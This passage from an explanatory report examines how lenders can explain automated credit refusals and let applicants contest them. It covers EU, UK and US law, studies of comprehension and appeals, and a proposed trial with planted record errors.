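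An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The company provided nothing more, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act. CK went to another court, which asked an expert what the company needed to disclose. The expert said it needed to disclose the data about her that it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

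The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The main purpose of this right is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) effectively, since they can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The organisation must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. The organisation has these duties even if the system is complex.

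For the lender, the words "actually applied" require P2. A letter that quoted the lender's old written policy instead of describing the model would not comply. The intelligibility requirement is close to P3, although the Court did not ask organisations to test whether people understand the explanations.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The lender might reply that its formula isn't complex, since it has three inputs and three weights. That could persuade a court if the lender left out the exponent and presented the score as a short sum.

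As a simpler alternative, the Court suggested that in a profiling case like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court left the choice to the national court and did not say how many variations an organisation must describe.

The Court of Justice gave CK less help with checking the explanation. The Austrian court had asked whether she must be able to verify that the decision was based on the information she received, and whether she must be able to contest it in a "real, profound and promising way". The Court of Justice required that she be able to contest it effectively, but didn't adopt the word "promising" or grant her the expert's list of other people's scores. She can check her own data through the general right of access in Article 15. She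 will usually need a regulator or a court to find out whether the explanation is faithful to the model, because they can demand information that she can't.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could withhold further information because its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally excluded access that would compromise one. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that no country can settle the matter in advance. An organisation that believes the information is protected must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person receives. The lender can therefore ask to keep its four numbers confidential, but the authority or court decides. The lender may rarely need to ask, because it can describe what would have changed the result without revealing the weights.

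### The refused applicant under EU law

Suppose the lender refuses the applicant automatically, and the two missed payments on her record are an error. She asks for an explanation and a copy of her data. The lender could reply that it used an income of 40,000 euros, a debt ratio of 0.5 and two missed payments, and that it would have approved her with no missed payments or an income above 68,000 euros. She could understand this reply without knowing statistics, and see from it which entry to dispute.

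A reply that mentioned only the income of 68,000 euros would not meet the Court's requirement that she understand which data the lender used. A more careful lender could add that it also considered "debt and payment history", without giving the values. That might satisfy Article 15(1)(h), but she would still be entitled to the values under the general right of access. The ruling thus makes it harder for a lender to hide an error by choosing a convenient counterfactual, if she asks for everything she is entitled to.

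The loan applicant has to ask for the recorded inputs because Article 15 of the GDPR is a right of access. The GDPR also requires organisations to give people some information about automated decisions in advance, but it doesn't explicitly require each refusal letter to list the recorded inputs. The lender normally has a month to answer, by which time she may have lost the flat or car she wanted the loan for.

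Once she proves the error, she can have the record corrected under Article 16 and contest the refusal under Article 22(3). Neither article sets a deadline for a new decision or explicitly requires the lender to approve her if her corrected score is 0.2. Guidelines from European data protection authorities do require a reviewer who has the authority and capability to change the decision and who considers any further information the person provides. A lender that followed them would have much of what P4 requires, but its own case should still state the promise to reverse wrong refusals.

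Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to the evidence that can win a challenge. The argument is strongest for incorrect inputs, which the rights of access and correction address directly. The right to express a point of view lets the applicant raise facts that the model ignored. A right to evidence of predictive multiplicity is harder to find, because "actually applied" refers to the model the lender used, not to others it could have trained.

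Consumer lenders also have a more specific duty under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, consumers are entitled to human intervention, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. They can request a clear explanation of the assessment, express their point of view, and ask the creditor to review both the assessment and the decision. The directive takes effect through national laws, so lenders have to check the details in each country.

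### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains its own right to explanation in Article 86, which MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* quotes and criticises. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. It applies when a deployer (the organisation using a system) bases a decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person subject to it considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

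Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can apply when a loan officer uses a score. Under its third paragraph, given in *Article 86 right to explanation of individual decision making*, it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation, so it should add little for fully automated refusals after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. It doesn't give people the right to challenge the decision, have a person review it or correct the data. According to a recital, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, but those rights have to come from other laws. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU for guidelines that link explanations to enforcement and redress.

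The AI Act treats systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. But a formula as simple as the lender's may not count as an "AI system", since the European Commission's guidelines on the definition exclude some uses of logistic regression. The GDPR covers automated processing of any kind, whether or not it involves an AI system.

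Article 86's date of application has become unclear. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council of the European Union postponed some of its rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. For Annex III systems, the Omnibus postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus neither amends nor postpones it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, takes the view that the dates of obligations the Omnibus doesn't address are unchanged. On that reading, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

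However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk, Article 6(2), is in the postponed part. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. It could also cite the new Article 111(2), which applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date. The AI Act, with the exception of its prohibitions, will bind them only if they significantly change a system's design from that date onwards. The AI Act counts deployers as operators, so a lender with an unchanged model might never owe an explanation under Article 86. (Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.)

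The lender's argument seems stronger for private companies, because Article 111(2) refers to "this Regulation" and not just to Chapter III. But no court has decided the point, so a lender writing its case in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR and consumer credit law than to claim that Article 86 does or doesn't apply.

The July Omnibus amends the AI Act and the rules on aviation and machinery, but not Article 22 of the GDPR, so the safeguards described above still depend on the existing text of that article. The Omnibus also states that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR. The Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a separate bill in November 2025. That bill would allow an organisation to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

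### The United Kingdom

The UK has replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions came into force in February 2026, organisations can make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity. A decision is solely automated if no person has "meaningful involvement" in it, so the rules would still apply to a lender whose officer approves every recommendation unread.

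The new Article 22C requires the lender to give the applicant information about the decision and to let her make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the decision. She also keeps her rights to correct inaccurate data and, on request, to receive meaningful information about the logic involved.

Article 22C doesn't specify how detailed the information about a decision must be or require that it be good enough to support a challenge. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling would supply such a standard. UK courts may take that ruling into account but don't have to follow it. The ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions recommends more than the Act expressly requires, but it is under review, so a lender shouldn't cite it as a settled interpretation of Article 22C.

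### The United States

American credit law is stricter than European law about giving reasons automatically, but much weaker on challenges. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses her, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

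The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered, which again amounts to P2. One of the methods it suggests for choosing the reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For the lender's formula, this gives the same ranking as the applicant's SHAP values, with missed payments first, then income, then the debt ratio.

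A letter listing these factors could help the applicant notice that her payment record is wrong. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, or tell her how many missed payments it recorded. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives her no right to an appeal or a human reviewer. If the missed payments came from a credit report, she could dispute them under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the credit bureau would normally have 30 days to investigate. That procedure doesn't cover records the lender keeps only for itself.

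The Constitution holds public bodies to a stronger requirement. Houston's school district used scores from a private company's secret software to decide which teachers to dismiss. The scores estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce them. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because, without access to the calculation, they had no meaningful way to find errors in the data or the code. Correcting one teacher's score could also have changed other teachers' scores, which discouraged the district from correcting any.

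The judge did not order the company to reveal its trade secrets. In his view, if a secret method prevents a fair procedure, the remedy is to stop using it for such decisions. This goes further than the Dun & Bradstreet ruling in one respect, since the teachers needed to be able to verify their scores, not just understand the reasons for them. But the ruling came before a trial and the two sides later settled, so the court never made a final finding of a violation. The constitutional guarantee of due process also restricts governments, not private lenders.

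State rules are starting to address some of these gaps. In California, businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with new privacy regulations. They must give people notice beforehand and, on request, explain the technology's logic and how they used its output. They must also let people opt out unless an exception applies. A business can qualify for one exception by offering an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. California's privacy law also exempts much of the information that lenders collect under federal financial privacy law, so the applicant might not benefit.

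Colorado's 2024 AI law was broader. As first passed, it required reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. But the legislature postponed the law before it took effect and debated replacing it, so the 2024 text may not reflect a lender's current duties.

The regimes compare as follows:

| Law | Explanation | Right to challenge | Human review | Correction of data | Must the explanation support a challenge? |
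|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | On request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | On request | Yes, by asking for a review | Yes | Through the GDPR | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, where it applies | No | No | No | A recital expects it to |
| UK rules | Information about the decision; its logic on request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not expressly |
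| US credit law | Specific principal reasons | No | No | Credit reports only | No |
| US due process, as in Houston | Enough to check the result | Yes, against public bodies | Depends on the case | Depends on the case | Yes |
| California's regulations | On request | Only where the business offers an appeal | Only in such an appeal | Yes, with exemptions | Not expressly |

### How regulation experts connect the two duties

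A legal right to an explanation and a legal right to a challenge can both exist without working well together. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design about how the two work together. The experts grouped 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions, using their own categories. They then discussed the French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm from the perspectives of a fictional claimant the algorithm had flagged and of the agency. Finally, they explored a map of the academic literature.

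The experts thought that connecting explanations with challenges was important for making both effective, mainly because it gives citizens more power. They distinguished descriptive explainability, roughly how a system reached its decision, from normative explainability, roughly why that decision was acceptable. Article 15(1)(h) mostly gives the refused applicant the descriptive kind, which is little help if she doesn't dispute her record but objects to how much weight the system gives missed payments.

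They also distinguished challenges in court from those outside it, and individual challenges from collective ones. A channel outside court matters because litigation can be slow. CK was still in litigation more than five years after winning a ruling over a 10-euro phone contract. Most of the rights in the table belong to individuals, so they suit a single clerical error better than a software fault that affects 500 borrowers.

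Schmude and colleagues report that assigning responsibility was one of the main difficulties in implementing the two duties. CK faced this problem because the phone operator had refused her, but Dun & Bradstreet knew how the score worked. The experts also warned that neither duty is effective if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values of trustworthy AI. If a welfare agency wanted to cut payments whether or not people were entitled to them, clearer letters and an appeals form would not fix that.

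The study is limited evidence about lending. The researchers recruited participants from European universities and public institutions, partly through their own networks, and asked them about the public sector. A bank's lawyers might have sorted the cards differently, and the interviews can't show whether the claimants would have found the explanations useful.

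## Whether people understand explanations and succeed in challenges

Legal rights to get an explanation and challenge a decision help the refused applicant only if she can use them, so P3, on understanding, and P4, on contesting, need evidence from people. Researchers have run many experiments on whether people understand models, and a good number on whether explanations and appeals make decisions seem fair. They have much less evidence on whether people who receive an explanation get wrong decisions changed.

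### Measuring understanding

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers set tasks that a person who understood the model should be able to do. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), the most common task is to predict what a model will do in a new case. Other researchers have asked people questions while they think aloud. The lender could use several kinds of question:

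| Measure | Question for the applicant | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Would the lender approve someone with your debt ratio and two missed payments, but an income of 60? | No, the score is −0.4 |
| "What if" | Would the lender have approved you with one missed payment instead of two? | No, the score is −0.6 |
| Knowledge of the model | Did the model consider how long you have been in your job? | No, it has no such input |
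| Spotting errors | Which entry in the lender's record disagrees with your bank statements? | The missed payments |
| Self-report | How well do you understand the refusal? | None |

Someone can do well at one task and badly at another. A mathematician could predict every score from the formula without noticing that the record is false, while the applicant could spot the false entry at once and still get the first two questions wrong. An auditor would want good results on prediction, but the error-spotting question matters most for P4.

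The choice of test cases also affects the result. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* points out that prediction tasks generally don't present the whole truth about a model at once. Someone who thought that two missed payments always mean refusal would get full marks on a test made up of typical cases, because they would be right about most people like the applicant, but they would be wrong about someone with an income of 80.

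Guessing also inflates the results. If a question has two possible answers and 70% of applicants get it right, perhaps only 40% knew the answer and half of the other 60% guessed correctly.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 people prediction and "what if" tasks on models that researchers usually consider readable. They counted the operations a person would need to run each model by hand, and found that accuracy fell as the count rose. By a simple count, the lender's formula needs seven operations: three multiplications, three additions or subtractions, and a comparison with zero. A linear model with 130 inputs would need 261. Although both models are linear, few applicants would work through the second without a mistake.

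An applicant can follow a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have been approved with an income above 68", without calculating anything. Huang and Grote cite psychological research suggesting that children develop the ability to think about how the past could have gone differently between the ages of five and twelve. But the applicant might still draw the wrong conclusion from the explanation. She might decide that the lender refused her because of her income, although her missed payments took more off her score than her debt ratio did and may not be hers. A comprehension test should therefore include questions that the letter doesn't answer, with "I can't tell from this letter" as the correct response.

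The self-report question is the easiest to ask and the least useful, because an applicant who received a clear but false letter could still feel well informed. The Alan Turing Institute's draft pattern for digital twins proposes refining explanations in response to patients' feedback, on the assumption that tests of their comprehension are good enough to guide the changes. That assumption matters because if the clinic collected only opinions, it could end up with explanations that patients liked more and understood less.

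### An experiment with readable models

The best-known experiments on this question tested whether people use a simple model better when they can see inside it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

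In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then assessed twelve more. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bedrooms to bathrooms, so it priced both apartments much too high.

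People who saw a model with two inputs and visible weights were best at guessing its predictions, which is the most common measure of understanding. But they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw a model with eight inputs and hidden weights. Following the model would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate than they were on average.

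More surprisingly, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who couldn't, so their own estimates were worse. The two groups didn't differ significantly on this measure for the two-bathroom apartment. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, had similar results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than people who saw the weights in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments. The researchers also reexamined the first two experiments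 and found that people who saw eight inputs with all their weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions.

Participants' stated confidence did not reliably indicate how closely they followed a model's predictions. In the first experiment, people given the visible model with two inputs rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people given the hidden model with eight inputs, but both groups departed from the predictions by the same amount. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

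These results bear more directly on the loan officer than on the applicant. The officer, like the participants, has to notice when a model's output doesn't suit the case, and giving her the formula could make her worse at this. The applicant is in a better position because she knows her own payment history. She is also dealing with a false record, whereas the participants faced a model that handled unusual inputs badly.

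Still, the remedies might also work for her. The lender could ask applicants how many payments they have missed before it shows them its own figure, or it could print "We have recorded two missed payments. Is this correct?" at the top of the letter. Either would draw attention to the entry that matters, which a full explanation of the formula might not do.

### Telling applicants how uncertain the model is

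The lender's case still lacks a claim about uncertainty. The Alan Turing Institute's draft pattern includes one, that any uncertainty from probabilistic techniques "can be communicated appropriately to patients", but leaves the team to decide what would be appropriate.

If the lender prints the applicant's probability of repaying as 0.20, she might think the model was only 20% sure of its decision. A frequency is harder to misread: "Of every 100 people with a score like yours, we expect about 20 to repay." The lender needs evidence for this estimate but probably has little, because it doesn't find out whether the people it refuses would have repaid. It has to rely on loans made under earlier rules or by other lenders.

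A range could show how much evidence supports the estimate. If the lender knows of 50 similar borrowers and 10 of them repaid, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. If it knows of 5,000 and 1,000 repaid, the range narrows to 19% to 21%. Both ranges are well below the 50% threshold, so the applicant could conclude that she wasn't close to being approved.

That conclusion would be wrong if she had never missed a payment, because all these figures describe people with two missed payments. With a correct record, her probability would be 0.55, which is outside both ranges. The ranges cover uncertainty about how such borrowers behave, but not the possibility that she isn't one of them. A narrow range might even discourage her from checking the record, because it makes the refusal look more certain than it is.

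The same problem affects lenders that use uncertainty to decide which cases a person should check. Suppose an officer looks at every application with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The applicant's true record would put her at 0.55, so the officer would look at her application. The false record puts her at 0.20, so the software refuses her and the officer, who might have caught the error, never sees the case.

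A message about uncertainty therefore needs its own comprehension questions. The lender could ask readers whether the 20% allows for mistakes in the record, and whether a different borrower with the same score might repay. It should also compare letters with and without the range by counting how many recipients of each check their recorded inputs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' results suggest that extra numbers could draw attention away from more useful information, although their study didn't test this kind of message.

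### Appeals that seem fair

Research on explanations and appeals together has mostly measured perceived fairness. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) used a loan refusal much like the one here. They first showed 58 people five kinds of explanation for a fictional refusal. The most popular, with 43% of the votes, combined counterfactuals with each input's influence on the decision. Participants also chose it most often as the best support for a challenge, but none of them had to make one.

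The researchers then asked what people would want to contest. Of the 58 people, 28 named the factors behind the decision or their weights, and 10 named the use of AI itself. An appeals service that only corrects records would not help most of these people. However, participants couldn't know whether a fictional applicant's data were right, so the study may understate how often real applicants would dispute their records.

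In the main experiment, 267 people read about Kim, whom a bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. Some learned how each piece of information had affected the decision and what would have changed it, while others learned only what information the bank had requested. Some read that an employee checked decisions when the algorithm's confidence was low. Depending on the version, Kim could not appeal, could object and add new information, or could ask a different person for a completely new decision. Participants then rated the process on scales from −3 to 3.

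Explanations had a large effect on how fair people thought the information was, accounting for about 22% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors didn't explain. Participants rated whether Kim had received thorough, reasonable, tailored and understandable information. Nobody tested whether they could predict a decision or find a mistake, so the result is evidence that explanations make people feel better informed, but it gives little support to P3. Of the 134 participants who saw explanations, 23 warned that more information could make the explanations harder to understand.

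A right to appeal improved ratings of the procedure, with no significant difference between the two kinds of appeal. The employee who checked low-confidence decisions had no detectable effect. People's overall sense of fairness depended more on the procedure than on the information. Even so, participants still didn't think that Kim had much of a say:

| Kim's options | Voice in the process | Influence over the outcome |
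|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Objection with new information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New decision by another person | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Yurrita and colleagues had also expected explanations to change the effect of a right to appeal, since a person needs grounds to appeal. They found no sign of this. But the participants only read about an appeal and didn't have to find grounds for one, so the result isn't evidence against P4.

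Writing an appeal may not improve people's opinion of an automated decision. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested several forms of appeal against automated content moderation in a large online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made participants feel more in control. In their appeals, participants often objected to more than the decision itself, including the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system.

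The two studies differ in both subject and method, so it isn't clear why they disagree. An appeal may look better to people who read a description of it than to people who have to write one. Or people may expect more of a bank than of a social network.

Neither result establishes whether appeals correct errors. A lender might earn good ratings for a while with a polite appeals service that never changed a decision, while another might correct every false record through a dull form that applicants resented. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, objects that most research treats explanations as ends in themselves, and argues that researchers should study their effects together with people's right to contest. She also wants explanations to cover the reasons for building and using a system, which would help the 28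 people who wanted to dispute the factors or weights. But she still proposes to measure perceived fairness. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, likewise study how the configuration of the decision maker affects decision subjects' perceptions of fairness.

### Who does the work of a challenge

Interviews with people who have tried to overturn real decisions give a better idea of what stands in their way. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied access to land and housing schemes near Chennai, India, and to affordable housing in and around Boston. They interviewed the people affected, administrators, and intermediaries such as lawyers, case managers and charity staff. The decisions did not involve algorithms, but the researchers chose these services because governments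 and development agencies are starting to use algorithms for similar decisions.

In both places, people needed clear information that they could act on, but this wasn't enough for them to contest a decision. They also relied heavily on intermediaries, who helped throughout the process, not only after a refusal. Karusala and colleagues call this help "accompaniment", a term they take from the physician Paul Farmer. It means staying with a task until the person who needs help considers it finished. A caseworker who explains an applicant's letter and gives her the address of the appeals office has not accompanied her if her record is still uncorrected.

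This is a serious problem for P4. A lender could write an excellent letter and still find that the applicants who succeed are mostly those with a lawyer or a well-informed friend. Karusala and colleagues want organisations to carry more of the burden by preventing wrong refusals and making challenges easier. This is another reason for the lender to confirm its records with every applicant.

People may also accept a decision they have good reason to dispute. Karusala and colleagues cite research on vulnerable people subject to AI decisions in areas such as lending, hiring and medical diagnosis. Feelings of obligation and belief in AI's authority were more prominent among them than scepticism or a sense of injustice. An applicant who feels grateful that a lender considered her at all is unlikely to dispute its decision by sending bank statements.

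*‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* (2024) draws on interviews with people who had lost their Instagram or TikTok accounts. It describes significant barriers to recovering accounts through the platforms' own appeals, particularly for transgender people and sex workers, who found the process opaque and unjust. In *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues asked people to propose improvements, and one theme was designing with compassion. Their paper opens with Lance Brown Eyes, whose Facebook account was suspended under a policy requiring real names. His main problem wasn't working out the reason, since he already had a good idea of what had gone wrong.

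More recent research starts from the needs of the people who make challenges. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people with varying knowledge of AI who had rented out their homes. The researchers wanted to know what information and procedures people would need to contest the decisions of a system that detects illegal holiday rentals. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) used three stages of participatory design to develop an interface that helps social counsellors understand and contest the output of a welfare fraud detection system. Designing for counsellors makes sense if intermediaries do as much of the work as Karusala and colleagues found. It would also change P3, because the lender would have to test whether both counsellors and applicants understand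 the explanation.

### Why a high success rate can mislead

Organisations that want to show that people can contest their decisions often have a figure to hand, the share of appeals that succeed. On its own it says very little. Consider two constructed lenders, each of which refuses 10,000 people a year, 500 of them wrongly. To keep the comparison simple, suppose that neither ever reverses a correct refusal:

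| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 50 | 1,000 |
| Refusals reversed | 40 | 400 |
| Share of refused applicants who appeal | 0.5% | 10% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 80% | 40% |
| Share of wrong refusals corrected | 8% | 80% |

Appeals succeed twice as often at Lender A as at Lender B, but Lender A leaves 460 wrong refusals in place, compared with 100 at Lender B. Lender A's success rate is high because only people with overwhelming evidence or great patience appeal. Appealing is easy at Lender B, so it receives more hopeless appeals, which lower its success rate.

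For P4, the important figure is the share of wrong refusals that end in a correction. It is the product of two others:

share corrected = (share of wrongly refused applicants who appeal) × (share of their appeals that succeed)

At Lender A, 40 of the 500 wrongly refused applicants appeal and all of them win, which gives 0.08 × 1 = 0.08. The reviewers may be excellent, but the other 460 people never reach them because they don't notice the mistake or don't act on it.

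The number of appeals is also hard to interpret by itself. There may be few appeals because the decisions are good, because the letters are useless, or because people have given up hope. If appeals fell after a lender rewrote its letters, the lender couldn't tell from the count whether the new letters had settled people's doubts or made it harder for them to see their grounds for appeal.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to report how many complaints they receive about their moderation decisions and how many decisions they reverse. They must also report disputes that users take to certified out-of-court bodies, along with the outcomes. The success rate is hard to interpret without the share of decisions that people challenge, which readers can estimate by dividing complaints by decisions. Platforms remove a lot of spam, and spammers have little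 reason to defend each post, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean that ordinary users can't appeal. Users who go to an out-of-court body are an even more select group, because many have already complained to the platform and lost.

None of these figures includes the wrong decisions that nobody challenged. To estimate how many there are, an auditor could take a random sample of unchallenged refusals and check the inputs against original documents. At Lender A, 460 of the 9,950 unchallenged refusals are wrong, so a sample of 400 would contain about 18 wrong refusals. Finding that many would be enough to undermine the claim that the 80% success rate seemed to support.

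### Testing P4 with planted errors

An audit of past refusals would show how many errors remain uncorrected, but not whether the lender's letters help people find them. To test that, the lender needs to run the trial suggested earlier, in which volunteers try to get planted errors corrected.

The planted errors have to change the decision. Suppose a volunteer has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 0.5 and no missed payments, so that the correct score is 0.2 and the lender should approve her. Any of these errors would lead to a refusal:

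| Planted error | Score | What she needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Income recorded as 30 | −0.3 | The recorded income |
| Debt ratio recorded as 0.7 | −0.2 | The recorded ratio and how the lender calculated it |
| Two missed payments recorded | −1.4 | The number of missed payments, preferably with dates |

An error in the debt ratio would probably be the hardest to catch, since few people know their own ratio. If the lender chose the errors, it might choose only false missed payments, which are easier to catch, and get flattering results. An auditor should choose them instead, in proportion to how often each kind of error occurs in real applications.

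Volunteers should use their own financial details where possible, because the test depends on what people know about their own lives. A trial with fictional files would instead measure how well people compare two documents. The lender would need the volunteers' consent, and a separate copy of its system to keep false entries out of anybody's credit record. The lender's reviewers shouldn't know which appeals belong to the trial, because they might check those more carefully.

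The comparison group, which gets a bare refusal, needs the same right to appeal as the group that gets the full letter. Each group should also include some volunteers whose records are correct and whose refusals are deserved, such as someone with a true income of 30, the same debt ratio and no missed payments. If reviewers approved those people too, the successful appeals against planted errors would be due more to the reviewers' leniency than to the evidence.

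Suppose that 300 volunteers with planted errors receive the full letter. Of these, 210 find the error, 150 of them appeal, and 120 get the refusal reversed. In the group that receives bare refusals, 45 out of 300 succeed. The success rates are 40% and 15%, and allowing for chance, the true difference is plausibly between 18 and 32 percentage points. The lender would have good evidence that its explanation helps people contest refusals.

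The lender would also know that 60% of wrongly refused applicants failed to get the refusal reversed even with the explanation. The 90 who never found the error may need a better letter. The 60 who found it and did nothing may need an easier channel or somebody to help them, which the lender could test by giving a third group access to a counsellor. The remaining 30 appealed and lost, which suggests a problem with the reviewers or their software. These results would support a claim that about 40% of applicants refused because of a false entry get the refusal reversed, but not the broader claim that "applicants can contest a refusal". Readers could then decide whether 40% is enough.

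The same volunteers could answer the comprehension questions and rate how well informed they felt. If those who felt best informed were no more likely to find the error, the lender could no longer offer satisfaction surveys as evidence for P3.

Volunteers who know they are in a study will probably read the letter more carefully than a tired applicant would, so the test is likely to overstate how many errors people catch. It could also understate their persistence, because a volunteer doesn't lose a home if she gives up. A test with planted errors in the record also doesn't cover people who accept their records but object to the weights, or who have facts that the model left out. The researchers could add a group with such facts by giving volunteers with two genuine missed payments a bank's letter confirming that a computer failure had blocked both transfers. Independent experts would have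 to agree in advance on whether the reviewers should then approve these volunteers.

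## Whether the properties together establish the goal

With the best evidence the lender could reasonably collect, its case that refusals are explainable to the applicants refused looks like this:

| Premise | Evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| P1: An interpretation technique makes the model's behaviour understandable | Staff who have only the formula reproduce a random sample of past scores | The formula starts from three recorded inputs, and nobody has examined how the lender produces them |
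| P2: The explanations are faithful | An auditor's test applications match the amounts in the letters, and she has read the code | Something outside the model refuses some applicants |
| P3: Applicants understand them | Refused applicants answer questions about their own letters | The people who agreed to take the test understand more than those who didn't |
| P4: Applicants can contest a refusal given the explanation they received | In the trial with planted errors, 120 of 300 volunteers with the full letter got the refusal reversed, against 45 of 300 without it | The other 180 volunteers with the full letter failed |

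*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. The lender's own evidence is a rebutting defeater for P4. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help. The lender has to improve its letters and appeals, or narrow P4 to the 40% that the trial supports.

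The defeater for P3 is undercutting. Suppose the lender invites 1,000 refused applicants to take the comprehension test, 400 accept and 320 of those pass. That is 80% of the people tested, but the share of all 1,000 who understand their letters could be from 32% to 92%, depending on how many of the other 600 do. Telephoning a random sample of the 600 would narrow the range. For P2, the lender can search its log for refused applicants with no score or with a score above 0, since the model can't have refused them.

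Even if each premise holds for most applicants, the premises may hold for different applicants. Suppose that, of the applicants refused because of a false entry, 95% get a faithful letter, 80% understand their letter and 40% get the refusal reversed. The share for whom all three are true could be anywhere from 15% to 40%. It would be 15% if the three kinds of failure (5%, 20% and 60%) fell on entirely different people. A lender that tests each premise on a separate group can't tell where in this range the true share lies, so it should run all the tests on the same volunteers.

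### Four true premises and an unexplained refusal

The defeater for P1 leads to a system that has all four properties and still fails the goal. Suppose the lender replaces the debt ratio with a "stability index" between 0 and 1 that it buys from a data company. The company's neural network calculates the index from years of card spending. The weight is still −2, so a higher index counts against the applicant. An applicant with an income of 40, no missed payments and an index of 0.7 scores −0.8 + 2.0 − 1.4 = −0.2, and the lender refuses her.

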